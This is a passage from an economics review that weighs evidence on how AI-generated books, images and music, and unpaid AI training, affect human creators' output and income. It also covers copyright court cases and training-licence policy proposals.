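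In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-used new books each month were no more popular than before, though books further down the rankings were more popular. The top of the rankings therefore shows little sign of the surprise hits that Waldfogel's account of digital music would predict from so many extra books.

**What were the extra books worth to readers?**

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated readers' benefit with a standard model of consumer choice. It infers each book's appeal from how much people use it, then calculates the value of the year's new books with and without the AI ones. When new books are a small part of what people could choose to do, the result is close to

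gain = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1.

Here a is AI books' share of all use of that year's new books, and σ measures how interchangeable new books are. If σ is 0, another new book is no closer a substitute for a given new book than any other way to spend the time, and if σ is 1, all new books are perfect substitutes. Reimers and Waldfogel took σ = 0.443 from their earlier research.

The estimated gain was 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Under the formula, these gains imply that AI books accounted for about 1 per cent of the use of new books in 2023, 6 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. With other values of σ, the estimated gain for 2025 ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent.

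The model can't produce a loss, because it assumes that an extra book never makes readers worse off. In practice, readers may waste time searching through bad books or buy one they regret. The model also assumes that AI had no effect on which books humans wrote. It overstates the gain if competition from AI discouraged some good human books, or if human authors would have written replacements for the AI books had those not existed.

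**Did established authors publish less?**

Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight small subcategories, including fantasy, economics, world history and US travel, to follow authors over time. They looked at authors whose first book appeared between 2010 and 2022, and adjusted for how output usually changes over a career. These authors' output was steady from 2020 until mid-2023, then rose above that level from 2024.

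This is good evidence against a collapse, but it can't rule out a modest loss. There is no comparison group of authors who didn't compete with AI books, so output might have risen even more without AI. The count also includes books that these authors wrote with AI, which could hide a fall in the books they wrote without it.

### Why did pictures and books come out differently?

AI pictures were much closer substitutes for human work than AI books were. Among recent illustrations by established Pixiv artists, those made with AI averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for the others. A company that needs a picture of a tennis ball has little reason to care who made it. AI books attracted less than half as many ratings as other books, so a human author probably lost few readers to each AI book.

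Readers also look for authors they know. Someone waiting for the next book in a fantasy series won't be satisfied by a stranger's book. This loyalty may be why the most popular new books held their place, and it would protect established novelists better than writers of travel guides. But a familiar name did not fully protect illustrators. The most prolific ones on Pixiv, who presumably had the most followers, cut their uploads the most.

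The timing also matters, because the Pixiv data end in March 2023, only six months after the release of a tool that could draw a finished picture. Language models took longer to become capable of writing a readable book, and hardly anyone used the AI books on Amazon in 2023, so authors have faced serious competition only recently. A book can take years to write, so some books published in 2025 were probably under way before their authors knew how strong the competition would be.

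Artists who work on commission may fare differently from those who make pictures before finding a buyer. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where clients order artwork. After an image model leaked online, they report, prices fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent. These figures are inconsistent as percentages, since 121 per cent more orders at 36 per cent of the old price would reduce revenue by a fifth. They are consistent if read as changes in logarithms, in which case prices fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

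Established artists kept most of that market. A client who orders a character for a game needs someone to understand the request and make changes, and an artist with AI tools can do that more cheaply. Lower prices bring in clients who couldn't afford a commission before. But revenue can rise even when each picture takes much less human work, so this result doesn't show that people drew more.

Part of the difference between pictures and books may come from how they were studied. Both studies of pictures have comparison groups, so they can detect a fall of 10 or 20 per cent even when other things are changing. The evidence on established authors has no comparison group, so growth in self-publishing could hide a fall of that size.

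### Half the new music, but few of the streams

AI-generated music shows an even wider gap between what people upload and what others use. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, for the first time. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October, but they made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties.

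AI music's share of streams on Deezer is low partly because the service labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Kim and colleagues propose a similar policy for art sites, with separate pages for human work. People might listen to much more AI music on a service that recommended it freely. The figure also covers all streams, including those of old songs, so AI's share of listening to new music must be higher if its tracks are mostly new.

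People may also hear AI music without knowing it. In November 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57 per cent of people had some. A single track in a playlist of hundreds would count, so these figures are consistent with AI music having a small share of streams. But they suggest that listeners who would rather hear a person won't always avoid AI music.

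None of these figures shows whether musicians are releasing less. If AI tracks take 1 to 3 per cent of streams and royalties, the direct loss to human musicians is still small. It could grow quickly if listening habits or recommendation systems change.

### What has happened to creators' incomes?

The clearest measured loss is in the stock-image marketplace. Sales of non-AI images fell by about 30 per cent and prices did not change, so income from those images should have fallen by about the same proportion. But fewer artists were sharing that income. Dividing sales by the number of remaining non-AI artists gives a fall of about 12 per cent in the 2025 version and almost no change in the 2026 version. Most of the loss therefore appears as fewer people selling non-AI images, with little change in the average remaining seller's income.

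In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (2026), the economist Christos Makridis compares American artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect less. He reports no clear fall in the more exposed group's earnings relative to the other group's soon after late 2022. The results for employment were mixed, and working hours responded more clearly than pay.

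This comparison would miss a loss that hit all artistic occupations equally. It also ranks occupations by what language models can do, which is a poor guide to how much image generators threaten illustrators. An occupation's average can also hide large losses for some workers, especially freelancers who lose a few regular clients.

Surveys of visual artists do find such losses. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association surveyed about 300 visual creators in March and April 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 per cent said AI had reduced their income in the past year, 9 per cent said it had increased it, and 49 per cent reported no change. A fifth of those who had lost income, or about 4 per cent of all respondents, said their sales had fallen by half or more. The most common explanation was that clients had replaced their work with AI.

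*The Silent Collapse*, by the picture-agency trade body CEPIC, cites an earlier British survey that also found losses. In that survey, by the Society of Authors, 26 per cent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI by early 2024. People who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such surveys, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. Still, the Japanese survey asked about gains as well as losses, and more than twice as many people reported a loss as a gain.

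Only 6 per cent of the Japanese creators had decided to stop creative work or were considering it, although 49 per cent expected their income to fall further within three years.

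## What do these results predict for AI training?

If competition from AI cut creators' revenue by a fifth and nothing else changed, people would probably make about 4 to 14 per cent fewer works. Making developers license their training data would prevent only part of that fall, because models trained on licensed or free works would also compete with human creators. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

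### Which past cases resemble AI training?

| Case | Change in protection | Rival product | Production costs | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian opera | Composers gained basic protection | The same opera at another theatre | No known change | New operas and how long they lasted |
| Longer terms | Owners gained years long after release | Copies of the same work | No linked change | New operas and films, sales of old books |
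| British novels in America | British authors had none, Americans kept theirs | Exact copies of British novels, loose substitutes for American ones | Not separated from other changes | Authors, royalties and prices |
| Music file-sharing | Effective protection fell | The same song | Fell sharply | New albums and their quality |
| Indian film piracy | Effective protection fell | The same film | Little change | New films and revenue |
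| Reuse of old works | Varied, mostly owners losing control | Reprints, or new works using part of the old one | Fell where access became freer | Citations, samples and reused images |
| Artists whose work went into training sets | Control over use for training | None at first on Unsplash, imitations on DeviantArt | Little change for those artists | Uploads to particular sites |
| AI works on sale beside human ones | No direct change | Loose substitutes | Fell for people using AI | Human-made pictures, books and sales |
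| Unpaid AI training | Owners lose control over one kind of copying | Loose substitutes in huge numbers | Fall for people using AI | Not yet measured against licensed AI |

The biggest difference between piracy and AI training is that training leads to a rival product. Samuelson (2025) points out in *Generative AI* that photocopiers, home taping and file-sharing gave ordinary people copies to read, watch or hear. Training copies are more like the ones Google made when it scanned books for its search engine. Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer for music services, said in the panel discussion *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025) that earlier technologies threatened how works reached their audience, while AI threatens the works themselves.

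Evidence from piracy could overstate or understate how much generative AI will cost authors. A pirated film is a much closer substitute for a cinema ticket than an AI-generated romance is for a particular novel, so each AI work should cost a given author less. But a single model can produce rivals to every book in a genre, whereas a pirated copy competes mainly with one film.

Another difference matters more for policy. If Indian cable operators had obeyed the law in 1990, the pirated films would have disappeared from television, but an AI developer that paid for every book it used would still have its model. The piracy studies can therefore suggest how creators respond to lost revenue, but not how much of that revenue copyright would save.

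### What would change if developers needed permission?

To isolate the effect of copyright, we need to compare output when developers train AI on unlicensed works with output when they train it only on licensed or free ones. Suppose people would write 100 novels a year without AI, 91 with licensed AI and 88 with unlicensed AI. Unlicensed AI would then reduce output by 12 novels a year, but only 3 of those would be lost because the training was unlicensed.

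Judge Vince Chhabria asked for this comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California. The authors suing Meta offered no evidence on it, which is one reason they lost.

Removing one book at a time from the training data would not be enough to show the effect of removing several together. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an AI work should count as infringing an earlier work if the model could not have produced it without that work. They model works as points in space and, in the simplest version, let AI produce anything between existing works. If there are four works, at 1, 4, 6 and 9 on a line, AI can produce anything from 1 to 9, including a work at 5. It can still produce 5 if any one of the four is removed. But if 6 and 9 are under copyright and both owners refuse permission, AI can produce only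 works from 1 to 4, which rules out 5.

Liang and Lu prove that dependence on any single work disappears as the number of works grows, unless people keep producing extremely unusual works. This may explain why a model would barely change if one novelist withdrew her books, but it doesn't show what would happen if all novelists did.

### How much weaker are models trained on free works?

Developers can build a useful language model without unlicensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. Two models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training budget, which came out about two years earlier, in February and July 2023.

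Comparisons with newer collections are less favourable. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared models of the same design trained on different collections of text. Two of the three permissively licensed collections gave worse results than every curated collection with mixed or unspecified licences, at every model size. The third came close to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, on the average of 11 tests, but mostly because of two tests on which exposure to instruction-like text helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. The paper concludes that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance, because the choice and filtering of texts matter too.

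Books seem especially valuable for training. *Stacked from One* (2026) found that models trained without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, were worse at predicting text. Chhabria also cites evidence that books help models write creatively and at length, and a Meta employee who called books the best resource the company could think of.

None of these researchers tested whether people would buy what the models produced. A model that scores slightly lower on a test could fail to sustain the plot of a 300-page novel and still draw a tennis ball just as well. The researchers also used small models trained on free text, whereas a developer that paid for licences could add modern novels. Licensed AI already exists in music. According to the US Copyright Office volume, the music generator Stable Audio was trained on more than 800,000 licensed audio files.

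The gap between AI trained with permission and AI trained without it is probably widest for imitations of a particular author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers preferred such imitations to the work of expert human writers. If a distinctive novelist could refuse permission, developers would lose the texts they most need to imitate her. A photographer of tennis balls would gain much less from refusing, because developers could use thousands of similar pictures instead. A permission rule would therefore protect distinctive work best, though generic work probably faces more competition from AI.

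### How many fewer works would people make?

A simple formula turns changes in revenue and cost into a change in output:

Q1/Q0 = ((R1/R0) ÷ (C1/C0))^e.

Q is the number of works, R is expected revenue per work, C is cost per work and e is the supply elasticity. The 0 marks the starting situation and the 1 marks the new one.

Suppose revenue falls by 20 per cent, costs stay the same and e is 0.5. Then Q1/Q0 is 0.8^0.5, or 0.894, so people make about 11 per cent fewer works. If costs also fall by 20 per cent, the two changes cancel out. This table repeats the calculation using the range for e that Telang and Waldfogel estimated for Indian film, 0.2 to 0.7.

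| Change in cost, if revenue falls by 20% | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −4% | −11% | −14% |
| Falls by 10% | −2% | −6% | −8% |
| Falls by 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls by 50% | +10% | +26% | +39% |

Only the elasticity comes from a measurement, and applying it here is a guess, because novelists and illustrators may not respond as film producers in Mumbai did. Stock images offer a rough check. Sales of non-AI images fell by about 30 per cent, and an elasticity of 0.5 would then predict 16 per cent fewer new ones. Photographers posted 15 to 20 per cent fewer, though much of that drop came before many AI images were on sale.

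The 20 per cent fall in revenue is also a guess, but it is based on sales data. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied self-published genre fiction on Amazon. By spring 2026, books with more than a quarter AI text made up about 20 per cent of observed sales. If all those sales would otherwise have gone to other books in the sample, the other books lost a fifth of their sales. The true loss from these books is probably smaller, since some readers would have bought nothing or borrowed an older book. But the figure leaves out people who ask a chatbot for a story instead of buying one, and any price cuts that human authors made to compete.

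The changes in cost are pure guesses. The formula also ignores the satisfaction of creating, so it understates the benefit of lower costs to people who create partly for love. The novelist from the decision rule, for example, expects £9,000 in revenue and £4,000 of satisfaction from a book that costs her £12,000. If her revenue and costs both fall by 20 per cent, the formula predicts no change, but her surplus grows from £1,000 to £1,600 because her satisfaction is still worth £4,000.

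The same formula can estimate the effect of unpaid training alone. Suppose unlicensed AI reduces revenue by 20 per cent and licensed AI would reduce it by 15 per cent. If e is 0.5, output under unlicensed AI is (0.80 ÷ 0.85)^0.5, or 97 per cent, of output under licensed AI.

| Share of the lost revenue that licensing would prevent | Works lost to unpaid training, e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
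| A tenth | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| A quarter | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Half | 2.3% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| All | 4.4% | 10.6% | 14.5% |

People who blame the whole effect of AI on unpaid training implicitly assume the last row. The top rows seem more realistic for stock images, where a weaker model would often be good enough, and the lower rows for imitations of particular authors. None of the past natural experiments could have detected a fall of 3 per cent.

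These figures leave out licence income and assume that licensed and unlicensed AI are equally useful to creators. If unlicensed AI cut the cost of making a work by 20 per cent and licensed AI cut it by only 10 per cent, the 3 per cent loss would become a gain of about 3 per cent. So even the direction of the effect is uncertain, at least if works made with AI count as output.

### Will unpaid training end professional creation?

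The Association of American Publishers told the New York court that AI-generated books could reduce publishers' sales and make their titles harder to find, according to Kang. This claim is much weaker than a prediction that professional work will end. Chhabria comes closer to that prediction when he warns that training on copyrighted works will often greatly weaken people's incentive to create.

The more extreme claim requires a very large loss of income. Even with an elasticity of 0.7, revenue would have to fall by 63 per cent to halve the number of works and by 96 per cent to reduce it by nine-tenths. Unpaid training does not take away income that creators already had, so the loss would have to come from competition. No loss measured so far for creative work as a whole is close to that size. An elasticity based on revenue losses of 31 to 40 per cent may not hold for much larger ones, but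 the claim still needs evidence that such losses are coming.

A profession can shrink much faster than the number of works, because amateurs go on creating even when nobody can make a living from it. If half of all novelists took other jobs and wrote at weekends, the number of titles might hardly change. Measuring the effect on the profession therefore requires data on incomes and hours as well as output.

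Samuelson quotes David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, who feared in 1982 that photocopying, video recorders and home taping were doing great harm to copyright industries. Hollywood later made a fortune from video, but producers in India lost heavily because of video recorders, so one failed prediction shouldn't reassure everyone about AI.

### Did Napster show that weaker protection does no harm?

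Napster's lawyers argued in 2000 that the service had not reduced the value of the record labels' copyrights and that no reduction was foreseeable. Economists writing for the US Copyright Office compare this to the argument that AI training only adds a new use of a work and doesn't replace any existing one. They expect training to add some new uses and replace some existing ones.

Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*, make a more careful argument from history. They note that a Venetian friar complained in the fifteenth century that printers were flooding the market, and that publishers later feared cheap paperbacks would drive out serious authors, but the market grew each time. They also cite an estimate that more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, and note that collections of old songs have still risen in value.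 Slater used to lead Google's work on information policy, but that is not a reason to dismiss the argument.

More works need not mean less money for each creator. New technology can bring in new customers, as paperbacks did, and the formula allows revenue to rise. But none of this shows that weaker protection is harmless. The growth in albums after Napster also reflects cheaper recording. The price of a song catalogue reflects what old hits earn, and those hits compete with new musicians for listeners. Video supports the claim even less, since film-makers gained from it in Hollywood, where they had effective protection, and lost from it in India, where they did not.

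AI may turn out better for creators than Napster did in one respect. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, told the panel in Rosenblatt and colleagues that file-sharing only moved existing works around, while AI helps artists make new ones. That is a fair point about the cost of making work, but the ability to produce new works also lets AI compete with artists who never use it.

### Does opera show that training must be licensed?

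Opera provides the best historical evidence for the Copyright Alliance's economic case for training licences. Composers in Lombardy and Venetia gained a new source of income from repeat fees, and output roughly doubled. If these fees also doubled a typical composer's income, the elasticity of output with respect to income would be about 1, and a 20 per cent fall in revenue today would mean 20 per cent fewer works. But the doubling of income is a guess, and some of the extra operas may have had other causes.

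Even if copyright caused the whole rise, the argument needs two more premises. The first is that training licences would be worth as much to authors as performance fees were to composers. Those fees could double a composer's pay for a successful opera, but there's no evidence yet that a training fee would do anything similar for a typical novelist. The second is that a licence would limit competition, as the 1801 law did by letting a composer stop a rival theatre from staging the same opera. But an author who sells a training licence helps build a competitor that can write as many novels as its users want.

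The evidence from opera therefore supports giving creators a right that earns them a lot of money, but it doesn't show that a training licence would be such a right. Judge Chhabria, who sympathises with authors in other respects, refused to count their lost licence fees as harm. He thought the argument was circular, because any copyright owner could claim to have lost a fee for the disputed use.

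### Will a flood of AI works displace authors?

Chhabria's own argument was market dilution. He reasoned that training on books helps a model write, and that people will use it to produce enormous numbers of similar books, which will take sales from human authors or make their books harder to find. He thought readers would still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but perhaps not a lesser-known one. AI might not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but it could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

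At least 44 of the 56 outside briefs in the New York case discuss dilution, according to Kang. Many critics say that copyright does not cover it. The Authors Alliance calls it "ordinary competition", and R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes the same argument. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm, though he accepts that indirect substitution may sometimes count. Liang and Lu's model supports his argument, since removing one author's books might change nothing even if removing everyone's would change a lot.

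These arguments are about what the law should count, and they could be right even if every novelist went out of business. Judge William Alsup, who decided the Anthropic case, addressed the facts more directly when he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also lead to many competing works. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can help one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. His reply is convincing as a prediction about markets, because the loss depends on the number of rival works.

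The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes a better factual objection in Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs*. It argues that the dilution theory treats all works in a genre as good substitutes, but fans of the *Bridgerton* novels may not want just any romance. Meta's expert found no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales soon after the release of Llama 3. That is weak evidence that authors' sales are safe, since people could already write books with other models and most of the plaintiffs were famous.

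**What has happened to book sales?**

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They followed 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, using daily sales data from one of the five biggest publishers. They checked the full text of each book with Pangram, the detector Reimers and Waldfogel used on short previews.

In their headline result, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Much of this comes from how they built the sample, which contains no books from before 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter and nobody had used AI, the total number of released books in the sample would have grown 13-fold by early 2026. Older books usually sell less than new ones, so revenue per selling book would probably have fallen too.

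A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days of sales. Among books without AI text, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where it rose by 35 per cent and where AI books had arrived latest and in the smallest numbers. That pattern fits dilution, but it also fits other explanations, such as a craze for fantasy or more human authors self-publishing, and eight genres is a small sample. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, even though AI books were already spreading.

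AI books also took a growing share of the top 25 places in each genre. Books without AI text held about 88 per cent of those places where AI books were rarest and 63 per cent where they were most common. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the number of places is fixed. But some AI books did find readers, and the most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales.

Books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Rosenbloum's account of music streaming suggests a possible reason. When a service divides a fixed pool of money according to use, every play of an AI track reduces what human musicians receive, even if the listener would never have bought their music. AI music that is only a loose substitute for theirs can then reduce their income almost as directly as pirated copies do.

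It is now reasonable to believe that AI books take some sales from human authors in self-published genre fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure whether those authors then wrote less. Reimers and Waldfogel found no fall in the output of established authors on Amazon, though lower sales could take years to reduce output.

There is less evidence that famous authors will lose sales. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), people's enjoyment of AI imitations contradicts Chhabria's assumption that a distinctive voice protects an author. But enjoying an unlabelled passage doesn't show that someone would buy a whole book by an unknown name. Readers who want a favourite author's next novel usually search for that author.

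**Would the flood be smaller without unlicensed books?**

Chakrabarty and colleagues compare books with and without AI text, so their sales figures can't show how many AI books would exist if developers had needed permission, but their analysis of phrasing offers a clue. They looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five other books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 per cent of the text in the 50 best-selling AI books and 38 per cent in the 50 best-selling books without AI text.

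This suggests that successful AI books draw on language found mainly in books. But human bestsellers share nearly as many of these phrases, which include stock lines such as a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water". A model trained on a few thousand licensed romances might learn to write the same way. The result also can't show which books a developer copied.

The New York court may have to rule with little evidence of this kind. On 6 October 2026, Judge Stein barred the authors from relying on a market-dilution study and struck an expert's supplementary report, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The exclusion does not show that the study's findings are wrong.

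### Do newer models change the answer?

Newer models make a large loss of revenue more likely. Most research on images covers generators from 2022 and 2023, and even the latest novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample came from models that developers have since improved. AI books' share of sales in that sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in spring 2026. Among books newly entering the top 25, the share with substantial AI text reached 31 per cent. Unions for creative workers told the New York court that an early OpenAI employee had predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing sales on Amazon as the company's models improved.

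If revenue losses grew to 40 per cent and costs stayed the same, the formula would predict 10 to 30 per cent fewer works. But better models also reduce costs. Of the 385 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data who kept publishing AI books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. Total output may therefore keep rising while people who write without AI produce less.

It is harder to say how better models change the effect of unpaid training. Licensed models should improve too, and once one can write a romance that readers enjoy, banning unlicensed training would remove much less of the competition. If models trained on free text stay about two years behind, a ban would mostly delay the competition by that long. But if readers choose only the best AI books, and those keep coming from models trained on everything, the lead from unlicensed training could matter for much longer.

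## Would paying creators for training keep output up?

Paying creators for AI training would increase creative output only if the money depended on making something new and reached people who would otherwise make less. The largest payment so far, Anthropic's settlement with authors, mostly fails to meet either condition. A fee for future works could meet both, but the best-known argument for such a fee depends on how much AI needs new human work, which nobody has measured well.

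### Old works and new ones

Suppose competition from AI cuts the revenue that a novelist expects from her next book by a fifth, from £9,000 to £7,200. If she values the satisfaction of writing it at £4,000 and her costs are £12,000, the book is now £800 short of being worth writing. A training fee of £800 for that book would just cover the shortfall. The same fee for a book she published in 2015 would make her richer but leave the next book £800 short.

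Payment for old works can still affect new ones. An author who can't borrow against an unwritten novel might use the money to take a few months off from another job. She might also conclude that her later books will earn similar sums. But Verdi wrote less once his old operas had made him rich.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, describe a policy that separates the two kinds of payment. Developers would get an amnesty for past training, perhaps in return for a single payment into a compensation fund, but would need permission for anything they used from then on. Active creators would gain and owners of older works would lose. The policy makes sense if the aim is to encourage new work, though a retired author whose books were used to train the first models could reasonably call it unfair.

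### Do artists work more when they earn more?

Peukert cites a 1996 study by the economist Ruth Towse, which found that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. One likely reason is that many artists have other jobs, and better pay for art lets them work less at those jobs. This suggests that the supply elasticity is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is. Extra hours also might not produce more works, since a novelist might use them to improve one book instead of writing two.

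Payment can also weaken people's desire to do something for its own sake. Peukert notes that most of the evidence comes from volunteering, civic duties and blood donation. Professional artists already sell their work, so a training fee seems unlikely to spoil their enjoyment of it. The effect on amateurs who share pictures for free is less certain.

If the elasticity from Indian film (0.2 to 0.7) applies, a fee that raised expected revenue per work by 5 per cent would increase the number of works by about 1 to 3.5 per cent. That assumes the creator receives the fee. Peukert quotes Towse's 2006 conclusion that the main benefits of copyright probably go to the business side of the cultural industries, and that collecting societies pay little to artists other than a few stars.

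A publisher's share can still encourage new books, because a publisher that expects a training fee for each new novel can pay larger advances or accept riskier manuscripts. Training fees for novels it published years ago don't give it a reason to do either.

Money that goes to stars probably does less to keep output up. De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider a scheme that divides fees according to each work's sales, and expect it to give popular creators a significant income and most owners very little. Most stars would have kept working without the money, though the prospect of higher earnings might attract a few more beginners.

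### How much have AI developers paid?

By September 2025, developers had signed licence deals worth at least $300 million with news publishers, scientific publishers and book authors, according to Peukert. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites a report that OpenAI offered between $1 million and $5 million a year to license news articles. An annual deal can encourage new work, because a newspaper that stops publishing will have little to sell when the contract ends.

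The Anthropic settlement is five times as large as that total. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the deductions that the judge approved in July:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101.6 million |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the three lead authors | −$20.9 million |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377.5 million |
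| Works claimed | 440,490 |
| Payment per work, before interest | $3,127 |
| Author's share after an equal split with the publisher | $1,564 |

According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the equal split is the default for most books still with a publisher, but textbooks and other educational works follow their contracts. Self-published authors keep the whole sum. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Books without a US copyright registration get nothing, according to the Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ*.

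The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, for the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this instalment was $2,203.56 per work, or about $1,102 for an author who receives half. Anthropic's last payment into the fund is due around 19 December.

For an author who earns $10,000 a year from books, $1,564 is about eight weeks' income. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider it small compensation for the threat they face from AI. But the payment would matter more if it came with every new book. An author who earns $10,000 a year and finishes a book every two years makes about $20,000 per book, so an extra $1,564 would raise revenue by 8 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.2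 to 0.7, such authors would write roughly 2 to 5 per cent more books.

The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement does not promise creators payment for training, because it concerned pirated copies. The notice to authors from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a claim about downloads from two pirate libraries. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the judge had already found the training itself lawful. On that reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a new novel can train on it without paying the author anything more.

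Extending the settlement's flat rate to future books would also let anyone use AI to produce a book in an afternoon and claim $3,127 for it. To prevent this, a scheme would have to exclude such books or pay according to sales, in which case most of the money would go to people who already sell well.

### Peukert's comparison of four policies

Peukert's model for the European Parliament is the most detailed attempt to work out whether paying creators is worthwhile. It is mainly about keeping AI useful. Peukert treats existing works as a stock that gradually goes out of date, and new works as a flow that replaces what has lost its value. Paying for existing works can't increase their number, so the purpose of payment is to keep new works coming.

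The value of AI to its users is

A = σ^2.88 × D × μ^0.5.

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent of 2.88 means that losing 1 per cent of the works reduces AI's value by nearly 3 per cent, because the missing works tend to differ from the rest. The last term, μ, is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the stock up to date, capped at 1. Peukert assumes that the stock loses 1.5 per cent of its usefulness a month.

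Peukert assumes that creators produce 21 per cent fewer works if they are not paid. This figure comes from the further fall in uploads on Unsplash after image generators appeared. It reduces μ to 0.79 and A by about 11 per cent. In the model, users' total benefit is proportional to the square of A, because a better product attracts more users and is worth more to each of them. The total benefit therefore falls by 21 per cent.

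A royalty can reverse a fall in creative output. Developers pay a percentage of their sales into a pool, administrators deduct their costs, and the rest funds works that would otherwise not be made. Once the output of new works is back to the replacement level, a higher royalty only raises prices.

Peukert compares four policies, using an experimental estimate that Americans get $97 billion a year in value from AI beyond what they pay for it. A statutory licence lets developers use any work at a rate that a public authority sets.

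| Policy | Works available for training | Payment | Total benefit per year | Creators' gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Lowest rate that restores the flow | $98.8 billion | $0.003 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion | None |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those whose owners object | None | $73.9 billion | None |

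The statutory licence comes out best because it keeps every work available for training and restores the flow of new works at the lowest price. An exception also keeps every work available, but creators produce fewer new ones. The opt-out is worse still because it also removes some old works from training. In the licensing market, owners negotiate fees so high that users lose $42 billion compared with the statutory licence, which is more than creators gain.

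Users also pay for the statutory licence, because AI prices would nearly double. Creators receive $2.2 billion and developers keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty is about half of sales, although Peukert describes the best rate as modest. Hardly anyone in the model stops using AI at the higher price, because people value it at far more than it costs. Creators end up only $3 million better off, since almost all of their royalties cover the cost of making the extra works. A licence meant to make creators richer would need a higher rate.

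### What does the result depend on?

The first crucial assumption is that output falls without payment. If output didn't fall, the total benefit under a plain exception would be about $101 billion on the same figures, more than under the statutory licence.

The Unsplash study only weakly supports this assumption, because the photographers may have withheld pictures without taking fewer. If they wanted control over their work, payment under a statutory licence may not bring them back, because the licence would take away their right to refuse.

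The second is that AI needs fresh works. If Peukert's other figures are kept, the statutory licence beats the exception only if a shortage of new works would reduce AI's total benefit by more than about 3 per cent. Peukert estimates a 21 per cent reduction, but does so by applying a fall in stock-photo uploads to everything people use AI for, including writing computer code and answering emails. A shortage of new stock photos would presumably affect those uses very little.

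Peukert's own evidence shows that some data go out of date much faster than others. On one news service, personalised recommendations lost all their advantage within a day and a half without new data on users' clicks. Text for training language models seems to lose half its usefulness in three to five years. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suspect that creative works age more slowly than inventions, and point out that romance novels have been around for a long time. So the argument is much more convincing for news than for fiction.

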